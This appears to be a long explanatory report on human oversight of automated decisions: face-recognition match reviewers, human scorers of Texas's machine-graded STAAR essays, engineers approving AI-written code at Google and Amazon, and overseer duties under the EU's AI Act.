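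Combining a person's ratings with an algorithm's does not always improve on the algorithm alone. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed ratings by 73 people, from students to examiners, and combined each person's with those of an older algorithm. The algorithm alone scored 0.947 and the combinations averaged 0.962, but about a quarter of the combinations did worse than the algorithm alone. When the researchers used only people whose own score was within 0.092 of the algorithm's, and left the other decisions to the algorithm, the average rose to 0.969 and no result was worse than the algorithm's own.

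The researchers chose the cut-off using the same data they used to measure the benefit, so the gain would probably be smaller with new people and photos. A second test produced a cut-off of 0.188, which suggests that each organisation would have to find its own and update it when the software improves. The method also averages two independent ratings, whereas a police officer who reviews the software's suggestion accepts or rejects it, and may reject it when it is right.

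### Better software leaves harder mistakes

The algorithms in those experiments are now out of date. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on good photos, current algorithms miss fewer than 1% of true matches while wrongly matching fewer than one in a million pairs of different people. At an error rate of one in a million, a search of ten million faces would still produce about ten false matches, and these would be very close lookalikes.

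Edakoth and colleagues tested how well 801 untrained people could spot false matches made by face-recognition software. Each person saw 12 pairs of high-quality photos chosen using one of four commercial algorithms. Nine pairs showed different people whom the algorithm would wrongly match at a given security setting. People accepted 8.5% of these false matches at the loosest setting, where the software wrongly matches up to one in 1,000 pairs, and 21% at the strictest, where it wrongly matches at most one in 100,000. They recognised only 67% of the true matches.

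The researchers warn that strict settings make human review less effective. Reviewers do miss a larger share of the software's mistakes under strict settings, about two and a half times as large. But the software makes only about a hundredth as many mistakes, so the total that gets past review is still much lower.

At the strictest setting, people accepted significantly more false matches from two of the four algorithms than from the other two, although all four were similarly accurate on their own. An organisation that compares only the algorithms' error rates could therefore buy one whose mistakes its staff are less likely to notice. The experiment used pairs of faces, and reviewers may well do worse with long candidate lists and blurry images.

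### Courses, mentoring and selection by test

Organisations often treat attending a training course as proof that someone is competent to compare faces. Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, reviewed 11 courses and tested four. All 11 taught facial anatomy and told trainees to compare features one by one. Only two referred to research on how often people make mistakes.

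| Course | Trainees tested | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two online courses of about an hour | 60 students | None found |
| Half a day, in person | 204 staff of an Australian agency | None found |
| Three days, in person | 32 staff of a British police service | Small gains on two tests, none on realistic casework |

The researchers tested people before and after each course, and compared them with people who took unrelated or ineffective training. After the half-day course, 93% of trainees believed they had improved. Trainees' own opinions are evidently a poor way to judge whether a course helped.

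The three-day course was meant to introduce examiners' methods to people who identify suspects from mugshots and security footage. Afterwards, trainees got 72% right on a test that resembled this work, while the comparison group got 71%. Poor image quality may have made fine details hard to compare.

Examiners usually train for much longer than reviewers, under senior colleagues who check their work and explain mistakes. This may be why they perform better, but Towler and colleagues did not test it. Examiners may also have started with more talent or interest.

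An organisation can instead use tests to select people, which raises a team's average without making any individual more accurate. In *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues (2018) gave 114 students several face tests, then had them check candidate lists of four faces a week later. The full group got 70.5% right, while those who had scored well above average on the face tests got 77.9%. The gain came mostly from a lower false-alarm rate, which was 13.1% for the high scorers and 20.8% for the full group.

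An earlier test with the same kind of candidate list best predicted the later results, with a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 and 0.46 for two standard face tests. This supports testing applicants on the job they will do. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* also advises against identifying super-recognisers by a single test or by their own opinion of their ability.

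Combining people's ratings helped more than selecting high scorers. On the same 0.5-to-1 scale, individual students averaged 0.873, groups of three unselected students reached 0.941, and groups of three high scorers reached 0.963. The researchers averaged the ratings by computer, so group members didn't have to discuss cases or settle disagreements.

Selected super-recognisers can match trained examiners on candidate lists. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports that seven super-recognisers got 76% right, examiners 69% and students 46%. The difference between super-recognisers and examiners was not statistically significant. But *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reports that examiners agree with one another more and use the whole rating scale, whereas super-recognisers tend to give very confident answers. A court or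 a colleague deciding how far to rely on an answer may find the examiners' ratings more useful, even if both groups are equally accurate.

### How match scores sway reviewers

Many systems show reviewers a match score and personal details for each candidate. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) tested the effect of such information on 149 members of the public. Participants compared a suspect's photo with photos of three candidates, all presumably innocent. In one task, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates match scores of 98, 90 and 84.

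On average, participants rated the candidate with the highest score as most similar to the suspect, at 4.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 and 3.2 for the other two. But the candidates' scores had no clear effect on whom participants identified as the suspect. Of the participants who chose someone, about a third chose each candidate.

Personal details had a stronger effect. In a second task, the researchers randomly described one candidate as having committed similar crimes, one as having been in prison at the time, and one as having served in the military. Of those who chose somebody, 51% chose the supposed repeat offender. This task used photos of Black men and the other used photos of white men, so the type of information may not fully explain the difference between the tasks. Most participants did badly on an attention check, and professional reviewers may behave differently.

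Stewart and Kukucka recommend hiding scores and personal details, and shuffling the candidates, at least until the reviewer has recorded a decision. They also suggest adding faces of people who could not have committed the crime, such as lookalikes who had already died. These would work as known-answer items, because a reviewer who picked one would be wrong.

### Tiers and second checks

In the Australian passport office, reviewers check the lists and pass suspicious cases to examiners. This saves the examiners time, but examiners, like arbitrators in breast screening, never see cases that have already been cleared. If reviewers passed on 60% of frauds and examiners recognised 80% of those, the office would catch 48%, fewer than either group would catch alone.

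White and colleagues tested the two tiers separately, so their results do not show how well the whole process works. NIST, the US standards institute, reports that averaging the ratings of all the examiners in an earlier study gave a near-perfect score of 0.997. It describes the averaging as a model of laboratories where several examiners consider a case. But real colleagues may influence each other, so the score also does not show how well examiners work together in practice.

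Stewart and Kukucka therefore want a qualified colleague to check each decision without knowing what the first person decided. The EU's AI Act also has a two-person rule for some biometric identification. A second check can prevent false matches, but it can also lead staff to reject more true ones. If two people like those in the study by Edakoth and colleagues judged each pair independently, and both had to accept a match, the share of false matches accepted at the strictest setting would fall from 21% to about 4%, and the share of true matches accepted would fall from 67% to 45%. In practice, a very close lookalike may fool both people, so the second check would prevent fewer false matches than this calculation suggests.

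London's Metropolitan Police has a unit of super-recognisers who compare security footage with mugshots by eye. New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) reports figures obtained by the unit's founder, Mike Neville. They show that people made about 80% of the force's 10,431 identifications from images in the year to March 2025, and software made the rest. The figures do not show how many identifications were correct or how many the unit made.

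### Police practice after wrongful arrests

American police have arrested at least 15 people since 2019 because of false face-recognition matches, according to an American Civil Liberties Union count cited in Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). One of them, Jalil Richardson, lived 400 miles from the crime in Jacksonville, and time cards showed he was at work when it happened. The software had scored him as an 85% match. The sheriff's office denied that the match was the deciding factor, but the only other investigative step Reason could identify was showing his photo in a line-up to the witness and the witness's brother.

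A photo line-up is a poor second check on a face-recognition match. The software selects the suspect because he looks like the culprit, and the police choose the other photos because they look like the suspect. An innocent suspect may therefore resemble the culprit more than anyone else in the line-up, and an honest witness is likely to pick him. Work records, phone data and fingerprints are better checks because they do not depend on his face.

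Detroit tightened its rules after three people sued over wrongful arrests. A 2024 settlement requires police to have independent evidence beyond a face-recognition lead before they seek an arrest warrant (Eurasia Review, *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*). Searches fell from 100 in 2023 to nine in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* (2026). Fewer searches mean fewer chances of a false match, but the figures do not show whether staff have become better at rejecting false matches.

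British police make more than 300,000 searches a year, and the rules there also require officers to corroborate a match. In 2026 the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, reported in *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* that some less experienced investigators did not know this. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* describes a Home Office survey of 779 people with access to the national police database. About a third were wrong or unsure about whether a match counts as legal evidence of identity, which it does not. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any face-recognition training in the past year. Only 13% of eligible users responded.

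Forces must also audit 1% of their search records. Two forces audited the required number and ten audited more, but 22 sent incomplete figures or none, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. Seven had not appointed an auditor.

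## Scorers who check machine-graded school essays

Texas tests its public-school students every year with the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness, or STAAR. The reading tests, for grades 3 to 8 and two high-school English courses, each include an essay and two short written answers. Since December 2023, software has scored the English-language answers first, and people have rescored at least a quarter of them. More than 3.2 million students took the reading tests in spring 2026, according to KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026). The results can affect whether a student graduates or has to take remedial lessons, and the state uses them to grade schools from A to F.

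Essays have no answer key, so Texas trains and tests its human scorers using scores that groups of educators have agreed on.

### How the engine scores an essay

An essay can earn up to three points for ideas and organisation and up to two for conventions such as spelling and grammar. An essay with no points for ideas gets none for conventions either. Each essay is scored twice and the scores are added, so the maximum is ten.

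The scoring engine, from the contractor Cambium Assessment, measures features such as grammar, spelling, sentence variety and paragraphing, and others related to meaning. It learns how these features relate to the scores people gave earlier answers. The Texas Tribune (2024) reports that the state collected 3,000 answers for this purpose, all scored by people in two rounds.

For essays, the engine uses two statistical models, one trained to predict the first human reader's score and the other the second reader's. Suppose the first model gives an essay a 60% chance of two points for ideas and a 40% chance of one, while the second gives each score a 50% chance. The chance of a total of four is 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%, the chance of a total of two is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, and the chance of a total of three is the remaining 50%. The engine reports three because it is the most likely total.

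Cambium first trains the engine on answers from earlier tests. Once people have scored a sample of the new answers, it retrains the engine on that sample and scores everything again, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. This adapts the engine to the year's questions, but the human scorers' shared habits can then affect essays that none of them read.

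### Which answers people score

The retrained engine's score is final unless the essay goes to a person for one of three reasons, as 29.2% of essays did in spring 2024.

| Reason | Share of essays |
|---|---|
| Random check | 9.0% |
| Unusual wording or an unusual score | 3.7% |
| Low confidence in the engine's score | 16.5% |

A separate model measures confidence by estimating how likely the engine's score is to match a human one. The tenth of answers with the lowest estimates go to people. The actual share was higher because the original and retrained versions of the engine each flagged about a tenth, and they did not always flag the same answers.

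The agency seems to have chosen the overall share as a target, not derived it from a calculation about errors. Its rules call for at least 25%, and the 2024 report suggests enlarging the random sample or flagging more low-confidence answers if a planned change would otherwise bring the share below that. Cost limits how high the share can go. KSAT quotes an agency spokesperson's estimate that having people score everything would require four to five times as many scorers and cost another $15 million to $20 million a year.

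Human scorers do not see the engine's score, and their own score replaces it. Blind scoring protects them from automation bias, whereas arbitrators in breast screening are exposed to it because they see what the AI system has marked. It also makes the random check a fair comparison between two independent opinions.

But the check leaves out answers that simple rules have already given a zero. In 2024 these made up about 10% of essays, and nearly 16% in grade 3. Most had fewer than nine words or consisted largely of text copied from the test. Others were blank, refusals to answer or mainly in Spanish. No person reads these essays before the results come out, so a wrong zero would probably be found only if somebody contested it.

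On the randomly checked essays, two human readers gave the same score for ideas 60% to 69% of the time, depending on the grade. Each of the engine's models matched its human reader 60% to 74% of the time. The engine therefore matches human scores about as often as human readers match each other, which is the standard it has to meet. These rates don't show whether the engine's scores or the readers' scores are correct.

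Agreement is lower for the total ideas score, which runs from zero to six. The engine's total matched the human total on 49% to 59% of essays and differed by more than one point on 7% to 13%. These figures are from the spring 2024 report, the newest evaluation of the engine listed on the Texas Education Agency's *Technical Digest* page.

### From training to dismissal

Pearson, another contractor, trains and supervises the human scorers. The Texas Education Agency's *Technical Digest 2023–2024* describes the controls on them:

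1. Applicants need a four-year college degree.
2. They study anchor papers, which are answers that show what each score looks like, and then score practice sets.
3. They take a qualification test on answers that staff of the agency and Pearson have already scored. Those who fail can try once more with different answers. A second failure ends their work on the project.
4. Once they start, the system mixes known-answer papers into their queue at random. These look like any other answer, and Pearson tracks how often the scorer gives the agreed score.
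5. Supervisors monitor scorers daily and answer their questions. They also reread a small share of answers, and their score then replaces the scorer's.
6. Scorers who have trouble applying the criteria must take further training and pass another test. Those who still fall short are dismissed.

Pearson also discards the scores given by a scorer who falls short and has those answers rescored. Many organisations that remove a bad reviewer let that reviewer's earlier decisions stand. Rescoring protects the students whose essays that person scored, provided the known-answer papers reveal the problem before the results come out.

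Educators chose the scores for the known-answer papers in meetings that aimed for consensus, so these papers probably include few essays that the educators could not agree on. A scorer may do well on them and still be erratic on essays that divide experienced readers.

The digest does not include the pass mark that the agency and Pearson set for the qualification test, and it does not compare scorers' test results with their later accuracy. Ricker-Pedley studied that link for the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, using a calibration set.

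The length of the test limits how strong such a link can be. Suppose scorers give the agreed score 70% of the time on average, and their true rates have a standard deviation of five percentage points. On a 20-paper test, luck adds a standard deviation of about ten points, twice the spread in true rates. The correlation between test results and true accuracy would then be about 0.44, compared with about 0.74 on a 100-paper test. Allowing a second attempt weakens the test further, as retakes do with the retailer's 20-item test.

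Mixing papers with known scores into live work partly makes up for a short entry test, because each one adds evidence of a scorer's accuracy. These papers also measure accuracy after hours of reading, when the scorer may be less careful.

### When two readers differ

Every essay that goes to people gets two readers. If their scores for ideas or for conventions differ by no more than one point, the scores are added. If they differ by more, an expert scores that part of the essay again, and the expert's score counts double. Here are three possible results for ideas:

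| First reader | Second reader | Expert | Total for ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Not needed | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | Not needed | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

This rule saves the experts' time for large disagreements, and adding the two scores is a sensible compromise for small ones. But it depends heavily on the expert's judgment. In the last row, if the expert gives a three instead of a two, the student gains two points.

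Short answers are checked less thoroughly. Only a quarter of those sent to human scorers get a second reader, with an expert settling any disagreement. For the rest, one person's score stands unless a supervisor happens to reread the answer.

### Who can appeal, and what happens

A school district can ask for a person to rescore a written answer. Parents can ask too, but the district's testing staff must submit the request, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023). The district pays $50 if the score stays the same and nothing if it rises. A rescore cannot lower the score, according to Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025).

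A district that chooses its cases well therefore risks little, but the fee can deter families. A Dallas principal told the newspaper that parents at his school, most of whom have low incomes, were unlikely to risk $50 on a second opinion. A district also needs staff to read the essays and decide which to contest.

Requests to rescore the reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. If the state charged for every unsuccessful request in 2026, districts owed about $2.6 million.

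| | Contested | Share that rose |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2025 (incomplete) | About 21,600 | 28% |
| Texas, 2026 | 64,489 | 21% |
| Dallas, 2025 | 5,420 | 35% |
| Dallas, 2026 | More than 5,100 | 34% |
| Alpine, 2025 | 79 | 37% |
| Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City, 2026 | 597 | 24% |
| Somerset, 2026 | 4 | 75% |

The figures for the last two districts come from KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026). A raised score also matters more for some students than for others. At one Dallas high school, scores rose on 22 of 59 contested tests in 2025, moving seven students from failing to passing.

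### Why the success rate is not the engine's error rate

Suppose the engine scores 10,000 essays, and a panel of experts would raise 1,000 of the scores, lower another 1,000 and leave the rest alone. The engine's error rate is 20%, whichever scores are appealed. If teachers appeal 600 scores that look too low, and 240 of them are, 40% of the appeals succeed. A district that appealed only the four most obvious cases might win three of them, a rate of 75%. If it appealed all 10,000, the rate would be 10%, because the scores that are too high would stay as they are.

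Districts also submit papers for rescoring for reasons other than suspected errors. One district official told the Texas Tribune, in an article republished by KSAT, that the district had submitted papers from students two points below the next performance level because the state was already rescoring those one point below. North East, a district in San Antonio, reviewed its scores and submitted none because it did not expect rescoring to improve students' results or school ratings.

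Between 2025 and 2026, requests tripled while successful ones roughly doubled, so the statewide success rate fell. Districts may have contested their most obvious cases first and then moved on to weaker ones. The state's new automatic rescoring also changed which papers were left to contest. Either could have lowered the success rate even if the engine had not improved.

Many scores would rise even if districts chose papers for rescoring at random. In the 2024 random check, the engine's total for ideas differed from the human total on 41% to 51% of essays. The average scores were almost equal, so people must have given the higher score in roughly half of these cases. A human rescore of randomly chosen essays would therefore raise the ideas score on about 20% to 25% of them. The statewide success rate is 21%, so it doesn't suggest that the engine does unusually badly on contested papers. The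 comparison is rough because some requests concern short answers or answers that people originally scored.

People had given the original score in 42% of the successful cases in 2026, although they scored only 28% of all answers in 2024. The successes therefore cannot all be the engine's errors. These figures do not show that people score worse than the engine, since they get the answers that are hardest for the engine to score.

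When Texas districts sued over computer scoring, the court did not accept the high success rates of appeals as proof that the engine was wrong. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote in July 2025 that a rescore can show whether the engine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which was right. The person who rescores an essay may also be mistaken, and since scores can only rise, some appeals will succeed because the reader was generous.

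The agency offers as reassurance that scores rose for less than 0.5% of written answers on the 2026 reading tests. But nobody contested most of the other scores, so this figure is as poor a measure of the engine's accuracy as Dallas's 34%.

The 2025 results for third-graders are harder to dismiss. Dallas contested about 450 of their tests, and 85% of the scores rose, nearly 40% of them by four points or more out of ten. Statewide, about 70% of contested third-grade scores rose. Such large increases suggest that something went wrong with a group of essays, although careful selection of tests to contest could explain the high success rate. One possibility is a mistaken zero for ideas, which also wipes out the points for conventions. If two readers then each give the essay one point for ideas and one for conventions, its score rises by four points. The published figures do not show how many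 of the increases began with a zero, or whether the engine or people gave the original scores.

### Automatic rescoring near a pass mark

According to the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level* (2026), human scorers have rescored the essay of any student within one point of the next performance level since December 2025, and state law requires this from the 2027–28 school year. Districts pay nothing for the rescoring, and schools don't have to request it.

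Automatic rescoring concentrates human effort where one point matters most, but only on tests just below the pass mark. A student who passed by one point keeps the result even if the first score was too high. Rescoring will therefore raise pass rates somewhat, even if the original scores were right on average. In Northside, another San Antonio district, automatic rescoring affected 23% of reading tests in grades 3 to 8, so the increase could be noticeable.

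## Engineers who approve AI-written code

Before a change to a program goes into a product, a second engineer usually reads it, asks for corrections and approves it. Engineers call this code review. Companies designed it for code that people wrote, but they now also use it to decide which AI-written code reaches users.

AI wrote about a quarter of Google's new code in October 2024 and half by late 2025, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. Chief executive Sundar Pichai wrote in an April 2026 blog post that the share was 75% and that engineers approve this code, as quoted in The Indian Express' *75% Google code now AI-generated, says Sundar Pichai*.

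Approval rights matter more as the share of code written by AI grows. Engineers think about each line they write by hand but may not read all the code they get from AI, so the reviewer may be the first person to examine it closely. Reviewers also have more to read. Google Cloud reports that a team in Google's Office of the CTO found that the bottleneck had moved from writing software to reviewing and integrating it. One of the team's changes was so large that no single reviewer could grasp all of it.

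Reviewing AI-written code also seems to take more discussion. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on code written by AI agents than on code written by people. The AI-written code may have had more problems, or reviewers may have trusted it less.

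AI can review code too, but developers adopted only 16.6% of its suggestions, compared with 56.5% of those from people. Some of the ignored suggestions may have been good, and the data end in November 2025, so they don't cover newer systems. In 94% of the few conversations where AI reviewed AI-written code, the same system had written the code, so it may well overlook the same mistake twice.

### Three approvals for one change

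At Google, almost every change needs three approvals, according to the chapter on code review in a book about software engineering by Google staff.

| Approval | Who can give it | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| "Looks good to me" | Any engineer other than the author | Does the code do what the author claims, and can others understand it? |
| Ownership | An owner of that part of the codebase | Does the change belong here, and can the team maintain it? |
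| Readability | Anyone certified in the programming language | Does the code follow the language's conventions and Google's best practices? |

One reviewer often gives all three approvals. Authors who have the rights can supply the second and third themselves. A team leader who owns the code and has readability therefore needs only a "looks good to me" from any colleague, while an intern also needs approval from an owner and from someone with readability.

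According to the chapter, reviewers should also avoid demanding a different design merely because they prefer it. But if a reviewer finds the code hard to understand, the author should treat the complaint as valid, because later readers will probably have the same trouble.

These rules assume that the author wrote the code. If Google treats an engineer who submits AI-written code as its author, that engineer's own certificate meets the requirement for readability approval. The certificate shows that the engineer can write good code, but not that they read the AI system's code carefully.

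### How an engineer earns readability

The scheme began when Craig Silverstein, one of Google's first employees, went through every new engineer's first major piece of code line by line. Chen and Barolak, in *Knowledge Sharing*, another chapter of the book, describe how it works now that Google is too large for one person to do this:

1. An engineer submits real changes in one language, such as Java or Python, to a central group of readability reviewers.
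2. The reviewers comment on matters such as structure, documentation, tests and the use of shared code.
3. The engineer corrects the code and submits further changes over time.
4. When the changes consistently meet the standard and attract few comments, Google certifies the engineer in that language.

Certified engineers no longer need anyone else's readability approval for their own code in that language, and can approve other engineers' code in it. The certificate covers that one language throughout Google's main codebase. Owners approve additions to their part of the codebase in any language, and each team decides how widely to grant ownership. For example, an engineer with Java readability can approve the style of another team's Java code, but an owner on that team must still agree to add it to the codebase.

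Around 2019, about 20% of Google's engineers were taking part in readability certification at any time, as authors seeking the certificate or as reviewers, according to Chen and Barolak. Only 1% to 2% of engineers were reviewers, all volunteers who already had the certificate. A former reviewer estimates in Modern Descartes' *Readability* (2023) that a third to a half of engineers were certified in their main language.

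Google's readability certification depends on samples of a person's work, whereas the upper tier of chatbot raters at GlobalLogic seems to have depended on degrees. The result also depends on who reviews the samples, and Google assigns that reviewer at random. The former reviewer recalls submitting a small improvement to an old file and getting criticism of the whole file, which probably added five to ten more changes to the work needed for certification. An engineer interviewed in HackerOne's *Getting the Certification to Review Code at Google* saw their progress displayed as a percentage, which a bad review could lower.

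Google's readability program lets engineers approve other people's code based on how well they write their own. Community Notes works the other way, requiring contributors to rate notes well before they can write any. Skill at one task probably helps with the other, but someone who writes good code may still miss faults in other people's. Google could test candidates' ability to find faults by giving them code with planted ones, but the published descriptions don't mention such a test.

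### What Google's evaluation measured

Some engineers saw Google's readability process as a hazing ritual that automatic style checkers had made unnecessary. Jaspan explains in *Measuring Engineering Productivity* that Google's researchers therefore examined whether the process was worth the time. The teams responsible for Java and C++ had promised to abolish it if it was not.

The researchers used three sources:

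- A survey of engineers who had just finished the process asked what they had learned, whether it had been frustrating and whether their team's code had improved.
- A quarterly survey of engineers showed whether those with readability were more satisfied with their speed and the quality of their code.
- Logs from Google's programming tools showed how long changes took to review, how much time authors spent getting them through review, and how long it took to submit them.

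Changes by certified authors took significantly less time to review and submit, even after the researchers allowed for length of service and the extra rounds of review that uncertified authors usually need. A large majority of engineers who finished certification were satisfied with the process and thought it worthwhile. Certified engineers were more satisfied with the quality of their own code. Google kept the readability scheme and improved its tools. The published accounts do not give the size of any of these effects.

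The speed result is hard to interpret. Certified engineers may write clearer code, but reviewers may also trust them and read their changes less closely. The satisfaction survey left out people who gave up or were still trying, and those who had just succeeded were probably in a good mood.

The researchers asked engineers to rate the quality of their own code because, Jaspan writes, no available measure truly captured it. The evaluation did not measure defects, and it predates the spread of AI-written code at Google, so it provides no evidence that certified engineers find more faults in such code than other engineers do.

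Google does not appear to have announced any change to readability since AI began writing most of its code. Engineers still approve AI-written code, according to Pichai, but he did not say which approvals it needs. Google has built an AI tool that flags violations of best practice during review and suggests fixes, according to DX's *Using AI to encourage best practices in the code review process*. The tool could take over some of the readability reviewers' work.

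If candidates are allowed to submit AI-written code for certification, the process will measure something different. A candidate could earn few comments because the AI system already follows Google's conventions, just as a post-editor can get a perfect score by leaving a flawless machine translation unchanged.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Readability certification depends on reviewed work, but a company can instead give approval rights to people of a certain rank. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon was doing this for AI-assisted code, but Amazon denied it.

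Amazon's website and shopping app had been down for nearly six hours that month. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the technology behind Amazon's shops, wrote in a briefing note that junior and mid-level engineers would need more senior engineers to sign off any AI-assisted changes, the Financial Times reported in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. The note also described a "trend of incidents" linked partly to "Gen-AI assisted changes", according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*.

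Amazon told Rogelberg (2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*) that junior and mid-level engineers did not need such a sign-off. It also said that the meeting was a regular weekly review, that only one of the incidents discussed was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code.

Fortune (2026) reports that an early version of a document for the meeting named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. The Financial Times had seen both versions. This suggests that at least one person at Amazon suspected AI-assisted changes, but it does not show that they were right. The sign-off rule may have been a proposal that Amazon never adopted, which would explain why a note mentioned a rule that the company says does not exist.

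In a public rebuttal, Amazon said the cause of the one AI-related incident was "unrelated to AI" and blamed a user error that its systems had allowed to spread too far. But Fortune also quotes Amazon's explanation that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki. AI therefore played some part, even if better safeguards would have limited the damage. If this account is right, a rule about AI-written code might not have prevented the incident, because the fault was in the advice the engineer followed.

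Unlike the disputed rule, which set a tier for the people who do the work, a separate measure set a quality tier for the work, based on the importance of the system. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes temporary safety practices for about 335 systems that can directly affect customers. Treadwell wrote that these practices would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shopping service.

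A rule based on rank would also put a heavy load on senior staff. Suppose a senior engineer signs off changes for six colleagues who each submit five AI-assisted changes a day. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take seven and a half hours. With less time, the senior engineer would have to approve some after only a glance. Google can certify more people when reviewers run short, and readability is easier to gain than a higher rank, as *Code Reviews at Google are lightweight and fast* points out.

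### The same code under a junior and a senior name

Rank can also influence how reviewers judge an author's work. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code. The researchers randomly attributed each piece to either a junior (Level 1) engineer or a senior (principal) engineer. A short message with the code also stated whether the author had used AI.

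Reviewers rated the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when it carried a junior engineer's name, and they rated the engineer as less competent. The differences were small, at 0.15 standard deviations for the code and 0.18 for competence. At 0.18, if two reviewers judged the same code under different labels, the engineer labeled senior would get the higher competence rating about 55% of the time.

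Junior and senior reviewers showed similar bias, so the bias does not seem to come from senior engineers favouring their own rank. The label did not change how many comments reviewers left. Reviewers never had to approve or reject the code, so the experiment does not show that senior authors get more faults past review.

Afterwards, the researchers asked participants which of four ranks the author held, and only 48.1% of the answers matched the label. Butler and colleagues think that many participants guessed the rank from the code, because their answers followed their own quality ratings much more closely than the label. If many had not noticed the label, its effect on those who did was probably larger than the average effect.

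The statement about AI use made no detectable difference. An earlier study at a Chinese technology company found that reviewers rated engineers who used AI as less competent, but only when the reviewers did not use it themselves. Nearly all the Microsoft participants used AI to write code. Some may have missed the one-sentence statement in the message.

Bias probably explains only part of the extra resistance that junior engineers meet in code review. In an earlier analysis of more than two million code reviews at Google, junior authors' odds of meeting strong resistance were about 2.6 times those of senior authors. Butler and colleagues estimate very roughly that bias could account for a third of this gap. The rest may reflect real differences in the code or the tasks. Those differences may shrink if junior and senior engineers submit code from the same AI system, which would make an author's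 rank an even poorer guide to code quality.

### Do senior engineers find more faults?

A rule requiring senior sign-off makes sense only if senior engineers catch faults that other reviewers miss. No published experiment appears to have compared senior and junior engineers at finding faults in AI-written code. Senior engineers may well be better at it, since they have seen more systems fail. However, length of service did not predict accuracy among the passport officers who checked face-recognition matches.

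In the closest study, *From Junior to Senior* (2026), five senior engineers each assessed the work of two juniors who had used AI tools to fix a faulty web application. The seniors saw the code, each junior's written summary and a record of which AI suggestions the junior had accepted. The researchers had already shown the seniors the three bugs, so the study could not test whether they would have found the bugs themselves. It also had no junior reviewers for comparison.

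Butler and colleagues had engineers review four pieces of code, three of which contained a total of eight planted bugs. Participants ranged from Level 1 engineers (10%) to principal engineers and above (24%). The study counted reviewers' comments but did not report which bugs the comments identified. Matching comments to bugs could show whether senior reviewers found more of them, but it would not show whether this holds for AI-written code, because the only AI-written piece contained no planted bugs.

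## Human overseers under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its oversight rules will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

The Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If an employer buys software that screens job applications, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The overseer is the person the employer assigns to watch the system and step in when it goes wrong.

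### What the law requires

Article 14 is mainly about how providers design their systems. As the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out, a high-risk system must enable its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- override or ignore the output, or decide not to use the system at all
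- stop the system safely

An overseer can be aware of automation bias and still rely too much on the system's output. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

Article 26(2) requires deployers to choose overseers with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need, according to Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024), which reproduces the official text. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and activities.

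Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising people in a crowd from camera footage. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, so it may not protect people from mistakes by those who review face-recognition matches for the police.

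None of these provisions requires an examination, a licence or a minimum amount of practice. The Act creates an EU database of high-risk systems, but these provisions do not create a register of overseers. ISO 18587 does not test translators either, but it specifies the degrees or years of experience they need. Under the AI Act, an employer can decide that a two-hour course is enough, unless a regulator or court disagrees.

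### What changed in 2026

An amending law called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, it postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. They will apply to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover from 2 August 2028.

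If a system is already on the market when the rules start to apply, the rules cover it only once its design changes significantly. A private employer could therefore use the same hiring software for years without having to appoint a competent overseer under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

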